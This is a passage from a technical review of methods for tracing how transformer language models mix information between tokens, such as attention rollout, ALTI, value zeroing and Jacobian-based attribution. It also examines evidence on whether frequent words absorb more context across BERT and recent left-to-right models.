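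$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^{(L)} = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Here $I$ is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ of $R^{(L)}$ is the share of token $i$'s representation that the method traces back to input token $j$.

Multiplying the tables adds up the influence along all the paths between two positions. In the example, information from "Ibsen" can move to "burned" in the first layer and stay there (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), or it can stay at "Ibsen" in the first layer and move in the second (1 × 0.3 = 0.30). The total is 0.51. A share of 30% per layer corresponds to an attention weight of 0.6, because the formula halves attention weights.

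Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that can flow from one position to another. In the example, "burned" can draw 0.3 from "Ibsen" along each path, for a total of 0.6, and 0.7 from its own input. These numbers add up to more than 1, so they are upper limits and not shares. The computing time for attention flow grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

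To test both methods, they trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a token for unknown words and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They then compared these falls with the influence each method assigned to the words. At the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for attention weights alone, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations were much lower for DistilBERT, a pre-trained model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, where the comparison was with derivatives: 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

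### Where rollout goes wrong

Rollout's most obvious weakness is its assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally at each layer. In BERT-base, context would then contribute an average of 48.6% per layer, so only 0.03% of a token would stay at its own position through all 12 layers. With the measured mixing ratio, 8% would stay.

A subtler problem affects any method that multiplies shares across layers. If "burned" takes 30% from "Ibsen" in each layer of an encoder, and "Ibsen" takes 10% from "burned", then after twelve layers both representations are about 75% "Ibsen" and 25% "burned". In longer texts, repeated multiplication also tends to give every token nearly the same mixture. A token's share of its own representation then nearly equals its share of every other token's, so a token that sends much influence automatically seems to receive little. Rollout over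 many layers is a poor way to test whether frequent words receive more and send less, because multiplication alone can produce that pattern.

In left-to-right models, the first token can draw only on itself, while later tokens keep drawing on it, so its share grows with each layer, as it did for "Ibsen" in the first example. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias towards early tokens and recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. Attention sinks should make the bias worse, since rollout counts heavy attention to the first token as content drawn from it, even when that token's value vector is short.

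Different attention weights can also produce the same output. If three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 2, even though the middle token's weight is only a third as large. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that such alternatives exist whenever a text has sufficiently more tokens than a head's value vectors have numbers. In BERT-base, where these vectors hold 64 numbers, this means any text of more than 65 tokens.

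Finally, rollout assumes that a token passes on its contents in the same proportions as it holds them. If the representation of "letter" is 20% "Ibsen", then what another token takes from "letter" is also 20% "Ibsen". But an attention head can select particular information, such as whether a noun is singular, and ignore the rest.

### Replacing the weights with measured contributions

*GlobEnc* keeps the multiplication but replaces attention weights and equal residual weighting with contributions measured by norms. It tests several versions of this method on BERT-base models fine-tuned for three tasks. The table gives the average rank correlations between each version's scores for the input words and a derivative-based measure of how strongly the correct answer depended on each word.

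| Contributions multiplied across layers | Film-review sentiment | Inference between sentences | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights, equal residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms, equal residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
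| The same, with both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Measuring the residual connection's contribution helped whether the method used attention weights or norms. Combining layers also helped. For film reviews, the full method reached only 0.41 when it used the last layer alone.

Including the first normalisation without the second made the scores useless. The two normalisations in each BERT layer have a few scale values that are unusually large or small, and these tend to work in opposite directions, so including only one distorts the result. For BERT-base, the correlation between frequency rank and mixing ratio was −0.84 before normalisation and −0.54 after the first. If the second normalisation largely reverses the first, −0.84 may describe the whole layer better.

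Ferrando and colleagues combined their distance-based contributions in the same way and called the method ALTI. In their token-deletion test, BERT's confidence on film-review sentences fell by 0.07 with rollout, 0.17 with *GlobEnc*, 0.22 with integrated gradients and 0.32 with ALTI. On longer reviews of businesses, the falls were 0.08, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.26, in the same order. ALTI's rankings were also more consistent than those of derivative-based methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting parameters.

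Adding the second normalisation made almost no difference to ALTI, which may be because distances depend less than norms on the few dimensions with very large values. ALTI leaves out the classifier that turns the last layer's representations into an answer, so it can't explain why the model chose one answer over another. This isn't a drawback for measuring context mixing.

### Value zeroing

Both ALTI and *GlobEnc* leave out the feed-forward network. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, included it by removing a token's content and running the rest of the layer. To measure how much token $i$ draws on token $j$ in one layer, value zeroing works as follows:

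1. Run the layer as usual and save the output for token $i$.
2. Set token $j$'s value vector to zero in every head, but keep all queries, keys and attention weights.
3. Run the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, both normalisations and the feed-forward network.
4. Calculate the cosine distance between the two outputs for token $i$, which depends only on the angle between them.

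Repeating this for every $j$ gives a table like the one for attention weights, with received influence in the rows and sent influence in the columns. Unlike masking, the procedure doesn't increase the contributions of the other tokens.

Value zeroing measures the change that a token makes, which can differ greatly from the size of its contribution. In the earlier worked example, the context's part had a share of 13% by norms whatever its direction. Removing it gives a cosine distance of 0.01 if it is at a right angle to the token's own part, and zero if it points in the same direction. (This ignores normalisation and the feed-forward network.)

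Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on sentences where grammar determines which word should matter. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the verb must be "do" and not "does" because "pictures" is plural. They hid the verb and had BERT choose between the two forms, and it chose correctly in 96% of the sentences. Only "pictures" determines the verb form, so a good method should show that the hidden position draws heavily on that word.

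Attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying the relevant word. Norms did much better, but adding the residual connection and the first layer normalisation made BERT appear to hardly use the word. Value zeroing gave the relevant word the most influence overall.

The researchers then ran two more checks. In the first, they used a simple classifier to predict from the hidden position's representation whether the answer was singular or plural, and tested whether this was easier at layers where a method assigned more influence to the relevant word. In the second, they combined the layers by rollout and compared the result with the effect of replacing each input word. The table gives rank correlations for BERT without fine-tuning.

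| Method | With the classifier, across layers | With the effect of replacing words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Norms of the heads' output | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Norms, with residual and first normalisation | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| *GlobEnc* | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

Value zeroing did best on both checks, but 0.26 is still a weak correlation. The first check is also limited because it compares only 12 layers and the classifier's task gets easier in higher layers, so any score that rises with depth would do well.

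Such rankings depend heavily on the test. *GlobEnc* did very well when judged against derivatives but failed when judged against word replacement. Mohebbi and colleagues question using derivatives as a standard, partly because different versions of them often disagree. In their first check, derivatives correlated with the classifier's results at about −0.9. But these derivatives measure how much the final answer still depends on what a position holds at a given layer. This dependence should decline once the hidden position has picked up the information, so the negative correlation doesn't show that derivatives are wrong.

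The team also disputes how to interpret low mixing ratios. The residual connection carries a representation that already contains context from earlier layers, so counting all of it as the token itself understates the mixing. This objection applies to measures of how much context a representation contains in total, but not to measures of how much one layer adds.

Value zeroing has two limits for comparing frequent and rare words. First, Mohebbi and colleagues scale each row of scores to sum to 1, which shows where a token gets its context but not how much context it takes in overall. The unscaled distances keep that information, and setting all the other tokens' values to zero at once would give a total. Second, value zeroing removes tokens one at a time, so, like masking, it understates the influence of words that occur more than once in a sentence.

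### Common words that matter in speech recognition

In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) applied value zeroing to five models that transcribe French. The French words "livre" ("book") and "livres" ("books") sound the same, so a model has to use another word, such as the article "le" or "les", to spell them correctly. The team collected 1,000 recordings in which all five models had correctly transcribed both the homophone and the word that determines its spelling.

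In the two encoder-only models, the spoken article strongly influenced the noun's representation in the middle layers. The other three models belong to the Whisper family, which has an encoder and a decoder. Their encoders made little use of the spoken article, and their decoders relied mainly on the article they had already generated.

Removing the article confirmed this. Silencing it in the recording greatly reduced the encoder-only models' confidence in the correct spelling but hardly affected Whisper's. Replacing the written article with a token for unknown words sharply reduced Whisper's confidence.

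Most of the deciding words in these recordings are articles and pronouns, which are among the most frequent words in French. A very common word can therefore have a lot of influence when it carries information the model can't get elsewhere. The researchers chose sentences with such words, so we can't tell from the result how often this happens in ordinary text.

### Derivatives and Jacobians

Derivatives can measure influence across many layers at once. Input token $j$ and the representation of token $i$ at layer $l$ are both vectors of $d$ numbers, so the derivatives between them form a table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns:

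$$J^{(l)}_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\partial e_i^{(l)}}{\partial x_j}$$

The input vector of token $j$ is $x_j$, and the representation of token $i$ at layer $l$ is $e_i^{(l)}$. The partial derivatives of $e_i^{(l)}$ with respect to $x_j$ form one block of the full Jacobian, which covers all pairs of tokens. In BERT-base, one block holds 768 × 768 numbers, or about 590,000.

The chain rule combines derivatives across layers by multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers and adding up the paths, much as rollout does with shares. If "burned" were 70% its own vector and 30% that of "Ibsen" in each layer, both methods would give "Ibsen" a 51% share after two layers. In a real network, the Jacobians also account for signs, directions, the feed-forward network and shifts in attention weights.

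Brunner and colleagues reduced each block to its size and divided by the total, a method they call hidden token attribution:

$$c^{(l)}_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\lVert J^{(l)}_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert J^{(l)}_{i \leftarrow k} \rVert}$$

They applied it to BERT-base on 408 pairs of news sentences, with an average of 58 tokens per pair. A token's median contribution to its own representation was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. An even division among 58 tokens would give each less than 2%. The token itself was usually the largest single contributor, although in the last two layers another token contributed more in 30% of cases. At every depth, most of the context came from nearby tokens, but distant tokens contributed more in later layers than in earlier ones.

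The first-layer figure of 30.6% seems hard to reconcile with the mixing ratios, which leave an average of more than 80% to the token itself. Earlier layers mix more than average, but that can explain only part of the gap. Another likely cause is that hidden token attribution adds up the sizes of the other tokens' contributions, while the mixing ratio adds the contributions as vectors and then measures the size of the sum. Suppose a token's own derivative has a size of 1 and those of the 57 other tokens each have a size of 0.04. These 57 sizes add up to 2.28, which leaves the token a share of 30%. But 57 vectors of length 0.04 in unrelated directions add up to a vector only 0.30 long, and a ratio based on that vector leaves the token 77%. Because hidden token attribution adds sizes, it tends to give each token a smaller share of its own representation in longer texts, so comparisons between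 groups of words need texts of similar length.

### How identifiable tokens remain

Even when a token's own input contributes only a small share of its final representation, the token can usually be recovered from that representation. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear formula to turn each final representation back into its input vector, then looked for the closest input vector in the same text. This identified the correct token 93% of the time. Without the formula, the representations stayed close to their own input vectors up to about the fourth layer and then moved away from them.

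These results are compatible because picking one token out of 58 takes only about 6 bits of information, and a vector of 768 numbers can hold that along with a great deal of context. How easily we can recover a token therefore doesn't measure how much its input shapes its representation. A rare word could remain easy to identify even if most of its representation came from its neighbours.

### When derivatives and removal disagree

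Derivatives describe very small changes, while removing a token is a large one. A model can be insensitive to the first and depend heavily on the second. Consider a feed-forward block that detects whether a sentence contains a plural subject. Let $x$ be the strength of the evidence, and let the block subtract one neuron from another:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$$

With strong evidence, such as $x = 3$, the output is 3 − 2 = 1. The evidence is more than sufficient, so a slight change in $x$ changes both neurons equally and the derivative is zero. But removing the word that supplies the evidence sets $x$ to 0, and the output drops from 1 to 0.

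The opposite happens with tokens that receive heavy weights but have short transformed vectors, such as BERT's separator. If the weight is 0.9 and the transformed vector has length 0.01, the derivative is 0.9, but removing the vector changes the output by only 0.009.

Integrated gradients reduces the first problem by adding up the derivative over small steps from zero to the actual input. In the example, the derivative is 1 until $x$ reaches 1 and zero after that, so the total is 1, the same as the effect of removal. The method requires a separate calculation for each of many steps.

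### Derivatives in current language models

A full Jacobian takes a lot of computation because each backward pass, which works from an output back to the inputs, gives the derivatives of only one number. For a model with 2,000 numbers per token, a complete block would take 2,000 passes. *GlobEnc* reports that a variant of hidden token attribution took about two hours for 256 short sentences, while all the weight-based and norm-based methods together took five seconds.

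Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, avoid this by choosing one direction of interest in advance. Let $y$ be the final representation from which a left-to-right model predicts the next token, and $v$ the chosen direction. The influence of input token $t$ is

$$\text{influence}_t = \left\lVert v^\top J_t \right\rVert, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

The product $v^\top y$ is a single number, so one backward pass gives the influence of every input token. In one example, this pass took 0.027 seconds, while the prediction took 0.069 seconds.

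The choice of $v$ determines what kind of influence is measured. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the score of a particular next token. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change most affects the whole set of predicted probabilities. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$, which controls how confident the prediction is.

The team tested the three Scopes on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They set the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of the input vectors to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. On English passages whose last word depends on distant context, the resulting score for Llama-3.2 1B was 0.26 for removing random tokens, 1.19 for integrated gradients, 1.30 for Semantic Scope and 1.32 for the other two Scopes. Across the six models and two datasets, one of the Scopes significantly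 outperformed the best older method in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by a small margin.

The large gap between derivatives and random removal suggests that the effects of small changes are a useful guide to what matters, though they sometimes fail. But the tests concern one prediction at the end of a text and don't measure how much each word draws on other words. Position also affects influence, since later words have less text left to influence. Liu and colleagues also found high scores for early tokens in some texts, which they attribute to attention sinks. A comparison of frequent and rare words would therefore need to account for position.

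### Source and target in translation

A translation model can draw on the source sentence and on the prefix, the words it has already produced, when it predicts the next word. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the share of each prediction that comes from each of the two. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that had earlier identified the rare-word head. This version counts only positive contributions, so three inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −2 get shares of 75%, 25% and 0%. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the source and prefix shares add up to 100%.

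They trained English–French models on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. In the smallest model, they analysed 1,000 sentence pairs, each with 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens. The source share is 100% for the first target word, because no prefix precedes it. The share then falls as the translation gets longer, and drops especially sharply at the end-of-sentence token. The researchers suggest that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use next but requires more attention to fluency.

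The model relied more on the source when the prefix came from its own translation than when it came from a human one, possibly because the model's translations are simpler and contain fewer rare words. When the prefix came from an unrelated sentence, the source share fell sharply, even if the prefix was only one token long. Models trained on more data relied more on the source.

Voita and colleagues compared positions, prefixes, training methods and amounts of data, so their results don't show whether rare source words contribute more than common ones. However, the end-of-sentence token, which occurs in every source sentence, contributed far more to the translation than the average source token, an exception to the idea that common tokens contribute little. The final punctuation mark also contributed more than most source tokens.

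This seems to conflict with the norm-based finding that translation decoders place large weights on the end-of-sentence token but take only short vectors from it. Differences between the methods could explain this, since relevance propagation traces contributions back through the encoder to the input, includes the feed-forward blocks, and excludes negative contributions. The end-of-sentence token could therefore affect the translation by changing the representations of other source words, even if the decoder takes little from it directly.

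In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues extended ALTI to translation models, which makes it possible to compare source and prefix contributions without relevance propagation.

### Comparing the methods

The table includes the two methods behind most of the frequency results from 2019 and 2021, PWCCA and the mixing ratio.

| Method | What it counts | Cost | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PWCCA distance | Change in a group's representations across a layer | One run of the model and a comparison of many tokens | Which tokens caused the change, and whether it came from context |
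| Mixing ratio | Size of the context's part in one attention block | One run and a split of each block | The feed-forward network, direction, and context from earlier layers |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights along all paths | One run and simple multiplication | Vector lengths, the real residual, and selective copying |
| *GlobEnc* | Norm-based contributions along all paths | One run and a split of each layer | The feed-forward network, direction, and selective copying |
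| ALTI | Distance-based contributions along all paths | One run and a split of each block | The feed-forward network, opposing contributions, and selective copying |
| Value zeroing | Change in one layer's output when a token's content is missing | One extra run of each layer per token | Effects through keys, duplicated information, and later layers unless combined |
| Hidden token attribution | Sensitivity of a representation to each input token | Hundreds of backward passes per representation | Effects of large changes, and cancellation between tokens |
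| Jacobian Scopes | Sensitivity of one chosen feature of a prediction | One backward pass per prediction | Effects of large changes, and every other feature |
| Relevance propagation | Positive contributions to a predicted word | One backward calculation per prediction | Negative contributions, and mixing that doesn't affect that word |

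## Do frequent words still take in more context in current language models?

Frequent words probably still take in more context on average. In ten models released between 2018 and 2026, words that carry little information of their own, including most very common words, generally took in more of the surrounding sentence. There is less evidence on how much other tokens draw on frequent words. Across 67 language models, largely the same tokens in a text receive attention, but a word's frequency adds little to predicting which ones.

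### How much a word varies between sentences

A word starts from the same embedding wherever it occurs, so any difference between its later representations must come from its context or its position. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, used this fact to define self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between a word's occurrences. If $h_j$ is the representation of word $w$ in the $j$-th of $n$ sentences at some layer, then

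$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(h_j, h_k)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle, so a self-similarity of 1 means that the sentence did not change the direction of the word's representation. Suppose each representation has a fixed part of length 1 from the word itself and a context part of length $c$ that points in an unrelated direction in every sentence. The cosine between two occurrences is then $1/(1+c^2)$, which is 0.8 for $c = 0.5$ and 0.5 for $c = 1$. Like the mixing ratio, self-similarity reflects how large the context part is relative to the word part.

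It also has an advantage over the amount of change that Voita and colleagues measured, because the feed-forward block can enlarge a difference between two occurrences of a word but can't create one.

Ethayarajh applied the measure to BERT-base, GPT-2 and ELMo, a 2018 model that reads text with a recurrent network instead of attention. In nearly all layers of these models, even unrelated words have fairly similar representations. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between two random words averages about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity between random words in the same layer from each score.

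Self-similarity fell from the lower layers to the upper ones in all three models. Very common words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest scores in every layer, and the five lowest in ELMo were those of "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to". These words don't have many separate senses, so ambiguity can't explain the result. Ethayarajh suggested that the variation comes from the variety of contexts in which a word appears.

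That leaves open whether "the" takes in more from any given sentence. It might take in only as much as other words do but occur in more varied sentences. "Sonata" occurs mostly in sentences about music, which would shift its representation in a similar direction each time. The test sentences could add to this problem. They came from pairs that people had rated for similarity in meaning, so a rare word's few occurrences might include two near-copies of one sentence.

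### The same 128 sentences for every word

Cho and colleagues removed this difference by placing every word in the same 128 sentences, each with one empty slot. In one sentence, a man at a station checks when his next train would do something, and the slot replaces the verb. Every word therefore has the same surroundings and positions, so a word can't score as more variable just because it tends to occur in more varied texts. They measure the cosine similarity across the 8,128 pairs of a word's 128 representations and interpret low similarity as high absorption. They don't subtract a baseline for random words, but subtracting the same number from every word's score in a layer wouldn't change the order of the words.

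In most of the sentences, the slot comes at the end, so a left-to-right model can draw on almost the whole sentence when it processes the word. In ordinary text, many common words have less relevant text before them, so what a word takes in during the experiment may differ from what it takes in on average.

The researchers tested two masked language models, BERT-base and XLM-RoBERTa-large, and eight left-to-right models: Llama 3.2-1B, Llama 3-8B, Llama 2-13B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3.6-27B, Granite 4.1-30B and OLMo 3-32B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to choose about 50 words in each of 16 categories and counted how often the words occur in part of the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text.

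| Category | Average occurrences per million | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositions | 1,756 | in, because of |
| Pronouns | 1,151 | he, these |
| Conjunctions | 1,128 | and, although |
| Common verbs | 415 | make, sit |
| Common adverbs | 124 | often, gently |
| Common adjectives | 87 | happy, rough |
| Common objects | 51 | table, umbrella |
| Ordinary places | 21 | river, harbor |
| First names | 12 | Alice, Kevin |
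| Famous people | 5.4 | Newton, Rihanna |
| Interjections | 3.1 | wow, crikey |
| Rare adverbs | 0.83 | tacitly, doggedly |
| Rare verbs | 0.52 | abjure, winnow |
| Rare objects | 0.32 | sextant, goblet |
| Rare adjectives | 0.23 | jejune, bucolic |
| Famous places | 0.22 | Stonehenge, Petra |

The list covers a wide range of frequencies, but it omits "the", the most frequent word in English, and "a". It has common and rare sets of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which allow comparisons within one part of speech, but the rare sets contain errors. For example, twelve of the 48 "rare verbs" are nouns or adjectives, such as "balderdash" and "quixotic".

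### How much a word tells the model by itself

To measure how much information a word carries, Cho and colleagues put it into 150 questions with fixed answers, such as which age group the word refers to, and recorded how far it shifted the model's answer. They didn't use the word's frequency for this measure.

To get the answer probabilities, they attached each possible answer to the question and measured the model's loss, which is lower for text to which the model assigns a higher probability. They then applied the softmax function to the negated losses. In their illustration, a question about the gender of "Newton" gives losses of 3.2 for "male", 9.0 for "female" and 10.0 for "non-binary", so "male" gets more than 99% of the probability.

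Let $y_{i,j}$ be the answer probabilities for question $i$ and word $j$, and let $\bar{y}_i$ be their average over all the words. The information of word $j$ is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{150} \sum_{i=1}^{150} \mathrm{JS}\left(y_{i,j},\ \bar{y}_i\right)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a p_a \log_2 \frac{p_a}{m_a} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_a q_a \log_2 \frac{q_a}{m_a}, \qquad m = \frac{p + q}{2}$$

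Suppose a question has two possible answers and the average word gives each a 50% probability. A word that shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10% scores 0.147 bits on that question, while a word that shifts them to 60% and 40% scores 0.007 bits.

The answer can change only if information from the word reaches the positions where the model evaluates the answer. The score therefore comes close to measuring how much the word influences other positions, although the researchers treat it as a property the word has before the model mixes information between tokens.

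They preferred this score to frequency partly because of a thought experiment. If a token never occurred in training, its embedding would still be random, and so nearly at a right angle to the directions that the attention heads respond to. The token would hardly affect the output, yet a measure based on rarity would give it unlimited information. So we shouldn't expect influence to keep rising as words get rarer, because the model has seen the rarest words too seldom to have learned much from them.

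### What the ten models show

In all ten models, words with more specific meanings or lower frequency generally carried more information. For example, famous names such as "Newton" carried more than ordinary first names, although the average frequencies of the two groups differ only by a factor of about two.

Words with more information also took in less context. Cho and colleagues show this word by word for layer 9 of 16 in Llama 3.2-1B, and report a clear correlation in most models and layers. They plot the correlation for each layer but don't give the values or explain why the relation is weak or missing in some layers. The direction of the result is therefore clearer than its strength, and we can't compare its strength with the correlations Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT-base.

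This correlation is also between absorption and information, and the paper reports frequency only as category averages. That isn't enough to determine how frequency correlates with absorption. For example, if frequency had a correlation of −0.6 with information, and information had one of −0.6 with absorption, the correlation between frequency and absorption could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Frequency and absorption are probably strongly related here, given how far apart the categories are, but the paper doesn't test this directly.

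Even so, the study strengthens the earlier findings. BERT-base shows the same tendency under a method that covers whole layers and has little in common with the mixing ratio. The tendency also appears in the eight left-to-right models, a design that the 2021 work on mixing ratios did not cover. The study can't show whether the tendency disappears in small models, as it did in the smaller BERTs, because BERT-base is the smallest model in the set.

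### Ungrammatical sentences and long words

Putting every word into every sentence produces many ungrammatical sentences, such as one in which a traveller checks when his next train would "of". A model might process a misplaced word unusually, so Cho and colleagues repeated the test with only the grammatical sentences. They report matching results for BERT-base, XLM-RoBERTa-large, Llama 3.2-1B, Llama 3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

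This check removes the ungrammatical sentences, but it also loses one of the design's advantages, which was that verbs and nouns appeared in the same contexts. Few of the slots suit a preposition or a conjunction, so the scores for the most frequent categories must be based on a small number of sentences. It is reassuring that both tests support the same conclusion, since the full test's weakness is bad grammar and the restricted test's is unmatched contexts.

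The number of tokens in a word may also skew the results. "Great Wall of China" takes several tokens, and the researchers average absorption over all of them. In a left-to-right model, "China" can draw on "Great Wall of" in all 128 sentences, which makes its representation more stable even if it takes in a great deal from other tokens. Rare words and names of famous places tend to have more tokens than common words, so this alone could make them seem to absorb less.

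To rule this out, the researchers kept only two-token words, noting that every category still had a substantial number of them, and found the same pattern in the eight left-to-right models. However, the most common words, such as "in" and "he", are usually single tokens, so this control would remove them and keep items such as "because of". The control therefore supports the general relation between information and absorption better than it supports any claim about the most frequent words.

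### Why informative words send more

If "he" takes in information from its sentence, that information must come from another word. Cho and colleagues looked for these source words by applying singular value decomposition to the matrices of the attention heads. This method breaks a matrix into simple steps. Each step measures how far a vector extends along one direction, multiplies the result by a fixed number (the singular value), and produces output along another direction.

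A head has two combined matrices. The query and key matrices together determine how much attention one token pays to another, and the value and output matrices determine what it receives. Let $h_1$ be the representation of the receiving token and $h_2$ that of the sending token. Before the softmax and apart from scaling, the attention score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_r \lambda_r\, (q_r \cdot h_1)(k_r \cdot h_2)$$

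and the length of the vector that the head can deliver from the sender is

$$\text{length} = \sqrt{\sum_r \omega_r^2\, (v_r \cdot h_2)^2}$$

Here $\lambda_r$ and $\omega_r$ are singular values, and $q_r$, $k_r$ and $v_r$ are fixed directions that the head learned in training, not the queries, keys and values of a particular text. The score rises only when the receiver's representation aligns with $q_r$ and the sender's aligns with $k_r$. How much the sender then contributes depends on the size of its representation's components along the $v_r$ directions.

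These effects multiply. Suppose a head has one direction of each kind, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\omega = 0.5$, and the receiver reaches 1 along $q$. "Newton" reaches 3 along both $k$ and $v$, and "she" reaches 1 along both. The scores are 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The deliverable lengths are 1.5 and 0.5, and multiplying them by the weights gives contributions of length 1.32 and 0.06. "Newton" therefore contributes about 22 times as much as "she", although it reaches only three times as far.

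The researchers tested whether informative words have this advantage in all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B and a random 20% of the heads in Llama 3-8B. For each head, they took the three directions of each kind with the largest singular values and added up how far a word's representation reaches along them, for example as $\sum_{r=1}^{3} \omega_r\, |v_r \cdot h|$. This sum correlated positively with the word's information, especially for the $k$ and $v$ directions.

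The result for $v$ is more convincing than the result for $k$, because the sum ignores signs. Signs don't affect the length of the vector a head outputs, but they do affect the attention score, which is lowered by a long key vector pointing away from the query. The $k$ result therefore shows that informative words can strongly affect attention, but not that they receive more of it.

The deliverable length is also nearly the same quantity as the length of the transformed vector in the 2020 study of BERT-base, which found longer vectors for rarer words. The new result suggests that something similar holds in at least two left-to-right models. A comparison with random directions would help, because a longer representation has a larger component along every direction, but the paper doesn't report one.

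In one layer 11 head of Llama 3.2-1B, "pumpkin" attends to an earlier "Halloween". Setting one of the head's singular values to zero weakened this attention, which shows that these directions affect attention in practice. This supports the general account of how heads work, but it doesn't test whether informative words contribute more to other tokens.

How much a word absorbs also depends on which other words are present. Cho and colleagues placed two words in a short sequence, such as a noun followed by "who", and saved the representation of the second word. They then inserted that representation into questions about the second word and measured how much the answers changed. Nouns for people and animals changed "who" more than "which", plural nouns changed "are" more than "is", and male names changed "he" more than "she". The pattern reversed for nouns for things, singular nouns and female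 names. The rule that uninformative words absorb more therefore holds only on average across many pairs. The researchers also suggest that a word such as "he" might become an important source for other words once it has absorbed enough. If so, a common word could contribute little in the early layers and much in the later ones.

### Which tokens do 67 models attend to?

In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) studied how much each token influences others. They scored every token in ordinary documents, rather than starting with chosen words. A token's score is based on how much attention it receives from the rest of the text.

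For token $s$ in a text of $n$ tokens, the marginal attention of head $h$ is

$$m_s^{(h)} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,s}^{(h)}\, \left\lVert v_s^{(h)} W_O^{(h)} \right\rVert$$

Each term in the sum is an attention weight times the length of a transformed vector, a norm-based contribution like those Kobayashi and colleagues used. Marginal attention is a column average of these contributions. Summing across heads and dividing by the text's total gives each token a share of that total.

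The team computed these shares for 67 models from 38 families, with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents of 17 kinds. Because the models split text into tokens differently, they assigned each token's share to its characters and compared the characters. To correct for position, they divided each text into 50 stretches and removed the average for each stretch.

On average, a model's ranking correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other 66 models for the same document, compared with 0.02 for a different document. The average correlation between two models was 0.76. When developers trained the small model Pythia-410M ten times from different random starts, each version correlated at 0.94 with the average of the others. So models from different companies agree nearly as closely as repeated training runs of one model. Removing punctuation and spaces from the comparison raised agreement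 slightly.

Attention might still be a poor guide to influence, so Maiorca and colleagues compared it with a measure based on the Jacobian. If $J_{t \leftarrow s}$ holds the derivatives of the model's output scores at position $t$ with respect to the embedding of token $s$, the marginal influence of $s$ is

$$j_s = \frac{\sum_{t \geq s} \left\lVert J_{t \leftarrow s} \right\rVert}{\sum_{s'} \sum_{t \geq s'} \left\lVert J_{t \leftarrow s'} \right\rVert}$$

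In Qwen2.5-0.5B, marginal attention and influence had an average correlation of 0.635 across 85 documents. Using attention weights without the vector lengths lowered this to 0.534. Marginal attention is therefore a moderately good stand-in for influence, and including the lengths improves it, as it did in BERT.

Both measures also count a token's effect at its own position, which is not influence on another token. In the models the team checked, the current token accounted for a median of 22% to 48% of a prediction's total sensitivity to that token and all earlier ones. A word could therefore rank high by strongly affecting the prediction of the next word, even if it affected nothing after that.

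The agreement between models seems to come more from the prediction task than from the attention mechanism. The researchers proved that two sufficiently smooth models must have similar marginal influence if their next-token predictions stay close when the input changes slightly, given some conditions on how predictions depend on earlier tokens. In Mamba, a language model without attention, marginal influence had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.47 with the attention consensus, close to the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. As Pythia-410M trained, its agreement with other models stayed near zero until it predicted text better than a simple table of word-piece pairs, then rose to 0.84.

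So any relation between word frequency and marginal attention is probably similar across language models. But the relation between frequency and received context changed direction between small and large BERT models.

### How much does frequency predict?

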